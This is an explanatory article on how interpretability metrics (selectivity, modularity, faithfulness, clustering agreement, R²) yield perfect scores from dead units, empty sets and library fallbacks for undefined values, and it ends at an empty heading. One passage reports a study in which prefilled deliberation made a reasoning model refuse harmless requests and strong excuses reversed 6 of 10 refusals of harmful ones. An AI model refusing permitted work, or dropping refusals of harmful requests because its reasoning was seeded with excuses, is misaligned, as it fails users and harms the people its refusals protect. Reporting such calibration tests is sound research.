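# When interpretability metrics return perfect scores because of degenerate inputs

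## How a metric can be perfect when there is nothing to measure

Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit turns the numbers it receives into one number, its activation, which feeds into the next layer. An interpretability metric uses many activations to score a claim about the network, such as that its units specialize or that a proposed explanation matches what the network computes. Most metrics have an ideal value for the best possible case, often 1 and sometimes 0. When the data contain nothing for a metric to measure, the formula, or the code that implements it, may still return the ideal value.

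In a made-up example, a researcher scores ten units for specialization, on a scale from 0 (the unit responds equally to every category of input) to 1 (it responds to a single category). Four units score 0.5. The other six are dead, meaning their activation is zero on all the data. For these, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which the code happens to return as 1. The mean over the ten units is then (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8. If the researcher leaves the dead units out, the mean is 2 / 4 = 0.5. If they count as 0, it is 2 / 10 = 0.2. The same layer can therefore look strongly specialized or hardly specialized, depending on how the code treats dead units.

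Published metrics have to settle this too. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how selective the units of image classifiers are with the index

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε),

where μ_max is a unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest its mean activation for the other classes. The constant ε, set at 10⁻⁷, prevents a division by zero when a unit is dead. Such a unit therefore scores 0 / 10⁻⁷ = 0, and because the average runs over all units in a layer, this is the convention that gave 0.2 above. It is a cautious choice for anyone who wants to claim specialization, but not a neutral one. A live unit that responds equally to all classes also scores 0, so the mean cannot tell a layer of indiscriminate units from a layer of dead ones. In some of their experiments Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to lower the index.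 There 0 is the ideal value, and a unit that died would have counted as a success.

### Units, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Dead units are most familiar in networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of unit. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the result is negative on every example, the unit always outputs zero and is dead. Training adjusts a unit's weights only through examples on which the unit is active, so a dead unit keeps its weights and normally stays dead.

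Live units can also be hard to interpret. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many units that correspond to one concept. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, with one for each dictionary item, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and either penalizes activity in the latents or caps the number active at once. As a result, most latents are zero on any given input, and some are zero on every input.

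A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that is said to produce a given behaviour. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences, such as by predicting "C" after "A B C A B". In a small two-layer model, one component copies information about each word to the next position, and another uses that information to find what followed "B" last time. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its activation with zero, its mean or its value on a different input. They then compare the model's output before and after. To test a whole circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still produces the behaviour.

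Modularity scores are meant to show that a network divides into groups of units that are more closely related to each other than to the rest. In *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), for instance, the score is the highest value of a quantity called Q over all ways of assigning units to clusters. Modular structure does not imply specialization, which means that the groups or units do different jobs. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that on two of its three measures, specialization began to rise only once Q passed 0.49. A recent claim of specialization comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the top 0.1% of neurons for each task across six models and finds a mean overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

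Sparsity scores count the units or latents that are active on a given input. A low count is supposed to mean that the network's state consists of a few parts that a person could inspect one by one. Faithfulness scores rate explanations. For a circuit, the score is usually the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces, on a scale where 0 is the model's behaviour on an altered input and 1, the ideal, is the full model's behaviour.

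### What makes an input degenerate

An input to a metric, as opposed to an input to the network, is degenerate when the quantity that the metric compares, averages or divides by is constant, missing or zero. The formula is then either undefined or has a result fixed in advance, so the score carries no information about whether the claim is true.

Whether data are degenerate depends on the metric. Six dead units are valid data for a count of dead units but useless for a selectivity index. In a less obvious case, *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes each neuron by a signature, which lists whether the neuron is on or off for each sample. A dead neuron's signature is all zeros, and an always-on neuron's is all ones, even though its activation may vary a good deal between samples. Any two dead neurons have identical signatures, so a comparison would rate them as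 perfectly alike. The paper recommends excluding dead neurons from the comparison and reporting what share of the network they make up.

**Zero variance** is the most common kind of degenerate input, and dead ReLU units are its most obvious source. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, traced many deaths to the position of a layer's inputs. If the inputs form a tight group far from zero, the boundary at which a unit switches on usually misses the whole group, so the unit is either on for every example or off for every example. In agents that learned Pong through an untrained encoder, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the next layer stayed alive. Subtracting the average screen from every screen raised the number of live units to between 59 and 63.

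Large language models can also have dead neurons. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examined two open-weight models trained with the optimizer Muon and classed as dead about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, and about 5,630 of 524,288 in Rnj-1. Nearly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so changing the test data would not have helped. The paper's criterion for a dead neuron allows very small activations, and a metric that divides by a number close to zero returns noise instead of failing. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and suggests, without testing it, that the reason is their activation function, SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

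In sparse autoencoders, the share of dead latents depends heavily on the settings. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), it ranged from about 1% to 29% of the dictionary, and an extra training term that uses dead latents to reduce the remaining error cut the worst case from 2,713 dead latents to 38. Variational autoencoders, which compress data into a short list of latent dimensions, have a related problem called collapse, in which a dimension's average code stays almost constant whatever the input. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) name two conditions behind collapse, more dimensions than the data require and strong regularization. They also found that, after a correction for scale, collapsed dimensions still carried readable information, including the class label. A collapsed dimension can therefore be degenerate for a metric based on variance and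 still be informative for one that rescales first.

**An empty set** arises when a filter or a pruning step removes everything. Some circuit-finding methods delete each connection whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. On inputs where the model does not show the behaviour, no ablation changes the output much, so these methods delete every connection. Medical image segmentation has the same problem when neither the correct outline nor the predicted one contains any pixels. In that case *MeshMetrics* (2025), a software package, returns the best possible value, a distance of 0 mm or an overlap of 100%. That is defensible for a scan with no tumour, where an empty outline is correct. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the opposite convention. It defines a recovery rate as the fraction of dead latents that become active again and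 sets it to 0 when there were none to begin with, so an autoencoder with no dead latents receives the worst score.

**A single class or cluster** removes the contrast a score depends on. If filtering leaves only one category in a test set, every unit that responds at all responds only to that category. If a clustering algorithm puts all units into one group, all connections fall within that group. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) records its score for confusion between classes as undefined for tasks with one foreground class.

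**A zero difference in a denominator** mostly affects faithfulness. To compute its score, *Query Circuits* (2025) divides the gap between circuit and model by the change in the model's performance when the query is altered, caps the ratio at 1, and subtracts it from 1. In a made-up example, if the alteration changes the model's performance by 4 and the gap is 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.1/4 = 0.975. If the alteration changes it by only 0.05, the same gap gives a ratio of 2, and the score drops to 0. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats such extreme values as artifacts of the metric rather than major defects of the circuit. A perfect score becomes possible when the alteration doesn't change the model's output at all. Ablation then swaps in activations that lead to the same output, so any circuit matches the model and the ratio is 0/0.

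Too few samples can produce any of these conditions by chance. The variance of a single example is zero, and a correlation computed from two distinct points, if it is defined, is exactly 1 or −1. This problem usually affects latents that rarely fire. *Feature Starvation* notes that counting dead latents within one batch is noisy because rare features look dead in it, and its main count uses windows of 10,000 training steps instead. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) scores a component only if it has fired at least five times.

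### Three problems that resemble it

Some scores are too high even on ordinary data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several standard methods yield plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. The activations in an untrained network vary, so the metric does have data to measure. The error is assuming that an uninformative network would score near zero. Checking for constant activations or empty sets would not reveal this problem, but comparing the score with a suitable baseline would.

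A metric can also fail because someone optimizes for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed that simple methods can achieve much better, sometimes near-optimal, scores for explanations of text classifiers without making the explanations more faithful in any sense that people would accept. A dead unit scores 1 without any such optimization, but optimization can also produce degenerate inputs. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to increase selectivity, they recognized that a unit could get a very high index by staying silent on nearly all inputs. They checked for this and found that most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs at a training strength that had already hurt accuracy.

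Saturation is the hardest of the three to tell apart from a degenerate input. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes a test in which the experimenter wrote the opening of a reasoning model's deliberation. Openings that cast suspicion on harmless requests led the model to refuse them, while openings that excused harmful requests changed its refusal in 0 of 7 cases. A statistic for the asymmetry came out at 1.0, with a confidence interval of zero width, which suggested that deliberation could only push towards refusal. But when Reblitz-Richardson used a graded series of excuses, the strong ones reversed 6 refusals out of 10. There was an effect to measure, but the first test missed it because refusal of the harmful requests was already at the ceiling. The seven identical zeros were still a degenerate input for the confidence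 interval, which the analysis built by resampling them. Zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%.

### Why a perfect score draws less scrutiny

If a metric returns 1 when its result is undefined, the problem is harder to notice than if it returned an error, which would stop the program, or NaN ("not a number"), which would look odd in a table. Once the 1 is averaged with the other scores, readers can't pick it out. It may even make the result look more reliable, because identical scores shrink the error bars. For example, a layer of ten dead units that each score 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.

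Checks also tend to guard against bad scores. Reblitz-Richardson had a rule that a certain breakdown of a model's internal signal must account for at least 90% of the total. One breakdown accounted for 305%, which is impossible if the parts are right, but it passed because the rule set no maximum. This case comes from a single research program, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. Expectations probably contribute as well, since a high score for a claim that already seemed likely gives nobody a reason to check the code. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field's reliance on intuition has in some cases already led to illusory progress.

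The network's performance doesn't reveal the problem either. One of Norton's Pong agents scored +18.8 out of a maximum of 21 with only three of 64 units live. If a script gave each dead unit in that layer a specialization of 1, and each live unit scored 0.5, the layer would average 0.98. With 60 live units, as in the agents that saw centred screens, the average would be 0.53, and those agents also play Pong well.

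## Undefined values and what software puts in their place

Any metric that divides one number by another needs a rule for a divisor of zero. Researchers often use the rule built into a general-purpose library function instead of writing their own. One such metric is the Pearson correlation, which interpretability researchers use to compare units with each other and predicted activations with real ones.

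### When a correlation has nothing to measure

The Pearson correlation between two lists of numbers, x and y, is

r = Σ(xᵢ − m_x)(yᵢ − m_y) / √( Σ(xᵢ − m_x)² × Σ(yᵢ − m_y)² ),

where m_x and m_y are the means of the two lists. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. If x holds the activations of a dead unit, every xᵢ equals m_x. Every term in the numerator is then zero, and so is the first sum in the denominator, so the result is 0/0 whatever y contains.

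For constant input, the `pearsonr` function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns NaN and issues a warning. It also warns that rounding errors may distort the result if the input is nearly constant, meaning that the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean is below 10⁻¹³ times the mean. This check detects rounding problems but not activations that are constant for practical purposes. Multiplying x by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change r, so a unit that varies between 5.000001 and 5.000002 can correlate as strongly with y as one that varies between 0 and 10.

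Two samples can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. Let d = x₁ − x₂ and e = y₁ − y₂, both nonzero. Each value lies half the difference from its mean, so the numerator of the correlation is de/2 and the denominator is |de|/2. SciPy always returns a p-value of 1 for two samples, from which a careful reader can see that the correlation means nothing. But a script that averages the absolute values of many such correlations will report 1 and may not print the p-values.

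Rare activity can have the same effect in a large sample. Suppose two latents are zero on 1,000 inputs and both fire on one further input. One latent's activations are then a multiple of the other's, so r = 1, however strongly each fires. If each had fired on a different one of the 1,001 inputs, r would have been −0.001. One shared input is therefore enough to move r from about 0 to 1. The p-value doesn't help this time, because SciPy assumes that both variables are normally distributed, which these clearly aren't, and returns 0 for r = 1 in a sample of this size.

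### How NaN passes through a program

In plain Python, dividing zero by zero stops the program with an error. NumPy, the library most scientific Python code uses for arrays of numbers, instead follows the international floating-point standard and returns NaN. Almost any calculation that includes a NaN also returns NaN, so one undefined correlation among a thousand makes their mean NaN.

Comparisons can hide an undefined value. Under the same standard, any check of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to a number returns false. Suppose a test suite measures how much information leaks between two modules of a network and contains the rule "fail if leakage exceeds 0.1". If the leakage is NaN, the condition is false and the test passes. The rule "pass only if leakage is at most 0.1" gives the same results for ordinary numbers, but correctly fails the test when the leakage is NaN. Similarly,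 a filter that skips every value above a million keeps the NaNs.

Undefined values can also distort rankings. Python's built-in sort relies on comparisons, and it returns the list 4, NaN, 3, NaN, 5, NaN unchanged. NumPy's sort consistently puts NaN at the end. But if a script sorts units by correlation in ascending order and takes the last ten as the strongest, it selects units with undefined correlations first. NumPy's newer descending option also puts NaN at the end, so taking the first ten from a descending sort avoids the problem.

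The oddest case involves Python's `min` and `max`, which programmers often use to clip a score to the range from 0 to 1. On Python's bug tracker, Belopolsky (2011), in *Issue11986*, pointed out that `min(nan, 5)` gives NaN while `min(5, nan)` gives 5. Sulla, in *min max and nan*, shows the same pattern for `max`. Both functions keep the first value unless a later one beats it in a comparison, and NaN never wins or loses a comparison. Applied to clipping, this gives:

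| Expression | Result when the score is NaN |
|---|---|
| `max(0, min(1, score))` | 1 |
| `max(0, min(score, 1))` | 0 |
| `max(min(score, 1), 0)` | NaN |
| `min(1, max(score, 0))` | 1 |
| `min(1, max(0, score))` | 0 |

For ordinary numbers, all five expressions are equivalent. Belopolsky suggested that `min` and `max` should raise an error for NaN. Raymond Hettinger, a Python developer, replied that their results aren't guaranteed for values that have no complete order. Belopolsky also quoted William Kahan, a leading designer of the floating-point standard, who saw good reasons to return the ordinary number whether it comes first or second. That would make `min` and `max` consistent, but clipping still wouldn't be safe, because `min(1, nan)` would still be 1. NumPy's `maximum` returns NaN when either value is NaN, which Belopolsky regretted but which is safer for a metric.

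### Four common repairs

A researcher who finds NaN among the results usually replaces it with 0, averages only the defined values, adds a tiny constant to the formula, or clips the score. Each of these can change a score substantially, and whether it raises or lowers the score depends on details that a paper's methods section may not mention.

The effect of replacing NaN with 0 depends on when the code does it. Many clustering methods use distances between units, often calculated as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two units. If the code replaces an undefined r with 0 before calculating the distance, a dead unit lies at distance 1 from every other unit, which means they are unrelated. If the code calculates the distance first, the result is also NaN, and replacing it with 0 makes the dead unit appear identical to every other unit.

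In a layer of ten units, six of them dead, only 6 of the 45 pairs consist of two live units. If the average distance between two live units is 0.8, filling the undefined correlations with 0 gives a mean distance of (6 × 0.8 + 39 × 1) / 45 = 0.97, so the layer looks highly diverse. Filling the undefined distances with 0 gives (6 × 0.8) / 45 = 0.11, so it looks highly redundant. Filling the distances with 0 can also ruin a clustering, because each dead unit is then at distance 0 from every live unit, and an algorithm that joins units through their nearest neighbours will put the whole layer into one cluster.

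Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) replaced undefined correlations with 0 in *Is Attention Interpretation?* They trained networks to classify sets of 250 items, such as images of digits or measurements of single cells. The networks gave each item a weight, called attention, which people often read as the item's importance. Because the datasets were synthetic, the researchers knew which items mattered and could score how well attention picked them out. They then tested whether more accurate networks also had more informative attention, using the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation applied to ranks. On two of the nine tasks, every network had an accuracy of 1, so the correlation was undefined. The researchers reported it as 0 and explained in the table's caption that accuracy could not provide any information about the quality of attention on those tasks.

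That reasoning is sound but incomplete. On one of those two tasks, networks with the same perfect accuracy differed by up to 0.74 in their attention score, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the 0 stands in for an undefined value, while the −0.03 that the same table gives for another task was measured. With a harder test set, the accuracies might have differed, and the correlation could have had any value. Anyone who reuses the table would also have to remember the caption. The mean of the seven measured correlations is 0.19, and including the two zeros lowers it to 0.15. The difference is small because only two values were undefined.

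Averaging only the defined values avoids filling in a number for the undefined ones, but it leaves those cases out of the average. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes this problem in machine translation research, where researchers judge an automatic quality metric by how well its scores correlate with human ratings within groups of translations. If the metric gives every translation in a group the same score, the correlation is often undefined, and the usual practice is to drop the group. A metric can therefore get a higher average by giving constant scores within the hardest groups. In a made-up case with correlations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean is 0.45. If the metric gave constant scores within each of the last two groups, they would be dropped and the mean would be 0.75.

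To test this, *Ties Matter* created ties by sorting an existing metric's scores into a limited number of buckets, and confirmed that doing so can raise the correlation. It also concluded that someone could have exploited this in a 2022 competition, whose rankings ignored how many groups were left. The same thing can happen by accident when units are dead on the texts that are hardest to explain. Reporting the number of defined values next to the mean makes the problem easy to spot.

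The effect of adding a tiny constant, epsilon, depends on where it goes in the formula. For a numerator and a denominator that are both zero:

- 0 / (0 + ε) = 0
- (0 + ε) / (0 + ε) = 1
- 1 − 0 / (0 + ε) = 1

Leavitt and Morcos used a selectivity index of the first form. Scores that subtract an error ratio from 1 have the third form, where the same epsilon produces a perfect score.

Epsilon can also magnify rounding errors. Normalized mutual information measures how well two groupings agree on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2019 a user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, used it to compare a list of several hundred zeros with a list that was identical except for a 1 at the start. The function returned 3.99. With one item fewer, it returned 0. In the discussion, which Lightrun's *Odd (incorrect) behavior with normalized_mutual_info_score* reproduces, a maintainer explained that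 the code had replaced a zero divisor with an epsilon of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The numerator should have been 0, but rounding had made it about four times as large as epsilon.

A score of 3.99 is an obvious error on a scale that ends at 1. Clipping would have turned it into 1, a perfect score for two lists that share no information. Combining epsilon with clipping is risky because epsilon turns an undefined ratio into a very large one, which clipping then turns into the best possible value. The combination is harmless where the ceiling is intended. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses it to set how strongly training penalizes each latent, so an inactive latent receives the maximum penalty. The paper notes that this can eliminate latents too early and delays the adjustment at the start of training to prevent it.

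### What common libraries return

scikit-learn has several functions that compare two labelings, meaning two ways of assigning the same items to clusters. A researcher might use them to check whether a network's units form the same modules in two training runs. Mutual information (MI) measures how much an item's cluster in one labeling reveals about its cluster in the other. The normalized version divides MI by the average entropy of the two labelings, where entropy measures how widely a labeling spreads items over clusters. The adjusted version also subtracts the MI that chance alone would produce:

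AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (average entropy − E[MI]).

MI, its expected value and both entropies are zero when both labelings put all items into one cluster, so both formulas give 0/0. In Debian's copy of *_supervised.py* from scikit-learn 1.7.2, both functions check for this case before dividing and return 1.0, with the comment "This is a perfect match hence return 1.0." If only one of the labelings has a single cluster, both functions return 0.0.

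Other functions in the same file make different choices. The Rand index is the share of item pairs that both labelings treat alike, either together or apart, and its adjusted version corrects for chance. Homogeneity is high if each cluster contains items from only one class of a reference labeling, and completeness is high if each class stays in one cluster. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is based on the pairs that both labelings put together. For 1,000 items, the code gives these results:

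| Score | One cluster in both labelings | One class in the reference, two equal clusters in the other | Every item alone in both labelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized mutual information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rand index | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Homogeneity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fowlkes–Mallows index | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

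The homogeneity of 1 in the middle column is a fallback value. The reference has only one class, so its entropy is zero, and the code substitutes 1.0 for the undefined ratio, as it would for any clustering. In the last column, the labelings are identical, but the Fowlkes–Mallows index returns 0 because no two items share a cluster. The formula for adjusted mutual information is again 0/0 there, because chance alone would produce a perfect match. The code replaces both zeros with the same small epsilon, so the ratio is 1.

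None of this is easy to find without reading the code. The official documentation of scikit-learn's *normalized_mutual_info_score* doesn't mention the rule for single clusters.

The library documents its rule for R² much better. R² measures how well a model predicts a list of target values:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the targets from their mean).

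The best possible R² is 1, a model that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. If the targets are constant, the denominator in the formula is zero, and the result is NaN for exact predictions and minus infinity for all others. According to scikit-learn's documentation, `r2_score` replaces NaN with 1.0 and minus infinity with 0.0 by default, so that they don't disrupt automated searches for the best model settings. Users can switch this off by setting `force_finite` to false.

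The replacement makes the score change abruptly. In the documentation's example, three targets all equal −2, and exact predictions score 1.0. If one prediction is off by 0.00000001, the score drops to 0.0. A prediction that is off by 100 also scores 0.0, which is higher than the negative score of a poor model on targets that vary.

The jump matters when a model predicts many units at once, because the function averages their R² values with equal weight by default. Suppose three of eight units are dead and the other five each have an R² of 0.4. If the model predicts exactly zero for the dead units, the average is (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.4) / 8 = 0.63. If it predicts tiny nonzero values instead, the dead units score 0 and the average is 2 / 8 = 0.25. The function can instead weight units by their variance, which gives the dead ones no weight and returns 0.4 in both cases. The rule does not cover a single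 target, which always gives NaN, though two identical targets can score 1.0.

Other libraries treat the same input differently. TorchMetrics, a package for PyTorch models, returns 0 for near-constant targets, according to Lightning AI's *R2 Score*. In a PyTorch forum thread, *R2 score return -inf*, a user was surprised to get minus infinity on data that had caused no problem in scikit-learn. Another user said the likely explanation was constant targets and scikit-learn's default replacement. Changing libraries can therefore change a published score even if the model and data stay the same.

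Precision is the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct, so it is undefined for a class that the classifier never predicts. In scikit-learn, users can choose the value that replaces it with a setting called `zero_division`. The documentation page *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* gives an example with three equally common classes and a classifier that always predicts the first. The precision for that class is 0.33. By default, the other two count as 0, with a warning, and the average over classes is 0.11. If the user sets the value to 1, the average is 0.78. With NaN, the function leaves out the undefined classes and the average is 0.33. Recall, the share of actual positives that a classifier finds, has the same setting for classes with no examples in the data.

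The R package yardstick, from tidymodels (2025), leaves classes with undefined scores out of the average by default, so the same predictions would score 0.33 there and 0.11 in scikit-learn. Its warning also includes the number of true examples in each of those classes. A class with no predictions and many true examples points to a bad classifier, while a class with neither may be missing from the data.

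### When a perfect fallback value is justified

There is a good argument for returning the best value when two empty or trivial inputs match. Any object is at distance 0 from itself, including an empty outline. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) says the most mathematically consistent convention is to return the best value when both outlines are empty and the worst when only one is. Similarly, two labelings that each put all items in a single cluster agree, because both group every pair of items together.

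The convention can also make an average fairer. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) considers models that search for objects in medical images. If an image contains no object and the model marks none, its precision is 0/0. Counting this as 1 ensures that the model scores higher than one that raises a false alarm on the same image. If an image does contain an object and the model marks nothing, precision is also 0/0, but the paper favours leaving that image out of the average. The right fallback therefore depends on whether the image contains an object, which can't be determined from the 0/0 alone.

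Practice varies even within one field. *MeshMetrics* compared two other packages for scoring outlines and found that they handle empty outlines differently, and that rules also vary between metrics in the same package. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* uses two rules in one benchmark. When a structure is absent from both outlines, its overlap score is NaN and is excluded from the average, while its distance score is 0, the best value, and is included. In a hypothetical set of ten scans, if the structure were absent from both outlines in six and the other four had an average distance of 20 mm, including the six zeros would lower the average to 8 mm.

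In interpretability, the convention misleads readers who take agreement between two clusterings as evidence that a network has modules. Suppose a researcher clusters the units of ten layers in two training runs and reports the mean normalized mutual information to measure how reproducible the modules are. In six layers, the algorithm finds a single cluster both times, so the score is 1 by convention. In the other four, the score is 0.3. The mean is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.72, but 0.6 of that comes from layers with no modules. The six perfect scores are also fragile. If one unit out of 1,000 splits off in one of the runs, that layer's score drops from 1 to 0, although the two labelings still treat 99.8% of pairs alike.

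Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. Adjusted mutual information should average about 0 for random labelings, but shuffling a labeling with one cluster leaves it unchanged, so the shuffled version matches as perfectly as the original. Recording the degenerate cases does help. MeshMetrics returns a flag showing which outline was empty, and scikit-learn can return NaN for R² and precision on request. Scikit-learn's clustering functions have no such option, so researchers have to count the clusters in each labeling before computing a score.

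## Modularity and specialization scores

Researchers use "modularity" for two properties. A graph of units is modular if it divides into closely connected groups. A single unit is modular if it carries information about only one thing, such as an object's colour. A network can have one property without the other. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks with an extra loss term that discouraged clusters of units from interacting. These networks had smaller circuits but did not show more task specialization.

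The two kinds of score also fail on different inputs. Graph scores fail when a cluster has no connections to measure, and unit scores when a unit has no information.

### Three scores for a graph

To treat a network as a graph, a researcher makes each unit a node and gives each pair of units an edge weight A_ij. This can be the size of the connection between them or a measure of how similarly they respond. The degree k_i of a unit is the sum of its edge weights, and 2m is the sum of all degrees. Newman's modularity, Q, scores a division of the units into clusters:

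Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m),

where the sum runs over all pairs of units in the same cluster. The term k_i k_j / 2m is the edge weight to expect if connections were random but every unit kept its degree. There is an equivalent form that makes the arithmetic easier. For each cluster, take the share of all edge weight that lies inside it and subtract the square of its share of the total degree. Q is the sum of these differences. It is 0 when all units are in one cluster, and it can approach 1 but never reach it.

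The normalized cut, or n-cut, adds up a ratio for each cluster: the edge weight that leaves the cluster divided by the total degree of its units. Its ideal value is 0. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, use a third score, isolation, which is

W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

for a single cluster. W_int is the total size of the weights inside the cluster, and W_ext is the total size of those that cross its boundary. The isolation of a whole division is the average over its clusters, and the ideal value is 1.

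Dead units without edges don't change Q, because their degree is zero and so is every term that involves them. But if a clustering algorithm puts one of these units in its own cluster, that cluster's n-cut term and its isolation are both 0/0.

Suppose a researcher asks for four clusters and the algorithm puts three edgeless units in clusters of their own and all the other units in the fourth. No edge leaves the fourth cluster, so its n-cut term is 0. If the code also replaces the other three terms, which are undefined, with 0, the n-cut is 0 and the network looks perfectly modular. The average isolation depends on the fallback value, just as the mean specialization of a layer with dead units does.

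Q has a different weakness in that it tends to be high for graphs with very few edges. Suppose 40 units form 20 separate pairs, each joined by one edge of the same weight. Each pair holds 1/20 of the edge weight and 1/20 of the total degree. For k pairs, Q is therefore k × (1/k − 1/k²) = 1 − 1/k, which is 0.95 for 20 pairs. The result doesn't depend on which units are paired, so pairing them at random would also give 0.95. A correlation graph can become this sparse if a researcher keeps only the strongest edges.

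A ring of 100 units, each connected only to its two neighbours, has no groups. If a clustering algorithm cuts it into ten arcs of ten units, 90 of the 100 edges lie inside an arc, and the modularity Q is 0.9 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.80. A high Q therefore means little until the researcher has compared it with the Q of equally sparse random graphs.

| Graph and clusters | Q | n-cut (ideal 0) | Isolation (ideal 1) |
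|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate pairs, each a cluster | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Ring of 100 units, cut into 10 arcs | 0.80 | 1.0 out of 10 | 0.82 |
| Any graph, all units in one cluster | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution of a cluster without edges | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

When all units are in one cluster, no edge can leave it, so both the n-cut and the isolation are ideal. Soligo and colleagues avoid this by setting isolation to 0 when there is only one module. They need this rule because their algorithm keeps merging neighbouring modules as long as this raises the sum of the isolation and the adjusted Rand index, which compares the modules with clusters of units that have correlated activations.

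The rule doesn't cover slightly less trivial cases. If two units in a network of 64 connect only to each other, they form one module and the remaining 62 form another. Both modules have an isolation of 1, even if the connections among the 62 units have no clear structure. The rule can also fail if the activations form only one cluster. With scikit-learn's convention, merging all units into one module would then give an adjusted Rand index of 1, for a combined score of 0 + 1 = 1. A division into two modules with an isolation of 0.7 would have an index of 0, for a combined score of 0.7, so the algorithm would choose the trivial single module.

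In the study itself, high isolation had a better explanation. Soligo and colleagues trained agents to move around small grids and penalized long connections between units. In two of the three environments, strong penalties produced fully separate modules. The researchers changed the weights in individual modules, watched how the agents moved, and confirmed that the modules controlled movement along different axes. Before looking for modules, they had also removed the weakest weights and the least connected neurons, which gets rid of many stray units.

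### Graphs built from activations

Constant units are a bigger problem if the edges of the graph represent similar activations. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, one of the measures of similarity is the absolute covariance S_ij of two units, and its normalized version is

S_ij / max(√(S_ii × S_jj), ε).

Without the ε, this would be the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. The ε has no effect on units with ordinary variance, because the formula takes the larger of the two numbers instead of adding them. A constant unit has zero covariance with every other unit, so its similarities are all 0/ε = 0, and it has no edges and doesn't affect Q. Soligo and colleagues use the plain Pearson correlation, which is 0/0 for a constant unit, so their graph depends on how the code handles that result.

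Other similarity measures turn dead units into a module. One common choice divides the number of inputs on which both units fire by the number on which at least one of them does. For two dead units this is 0/0, and many implementations return 1 because the two sets of inputs are identical. Consider a made-up layer with 40 live and 24 dead units, in which every pair of live units has a similarity of 0.2. The live units have no group structure, so their Q is 0. But the dead units now have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the live ones. The 276 pairs of dead units have a total edge weight of 276 and the 780 pairs of live units a total of 156, so

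Q = 1 − (276/432)² − (156/432)² = 0.46.

The layer appears to have two clear modules, one of which does nothing.

Dead units can distort the number of clusters even when they have no edges. *Clustering units in neural networks* calculates this number as e to the power of the entropy of the clusters' shares of units. Q is the same wherever edgeless units are placed, so an algorithm that maximizes Q may put them in any cluster or give each its own. If the 40 live units form two equal clusters and each of the 24 dead units gets its own, the formula gives 9.8 clusters. If all the dead units join one of the live clusters, it gives 1.9.

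Active units can also produce a high Q. In *Clustering units*, networks learned to recognize handwritten digits. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised Q more than any other method the researchers tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can stand in for a unit that is switched off. The researchers write that this has little to do with the common-sense meaning of a module. They also question whether the random connections assumed in Q are the right comparison for similarities between units, since Q was developed for networks in which a connection either exists or doesn't.

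### Networks with shuffled weights

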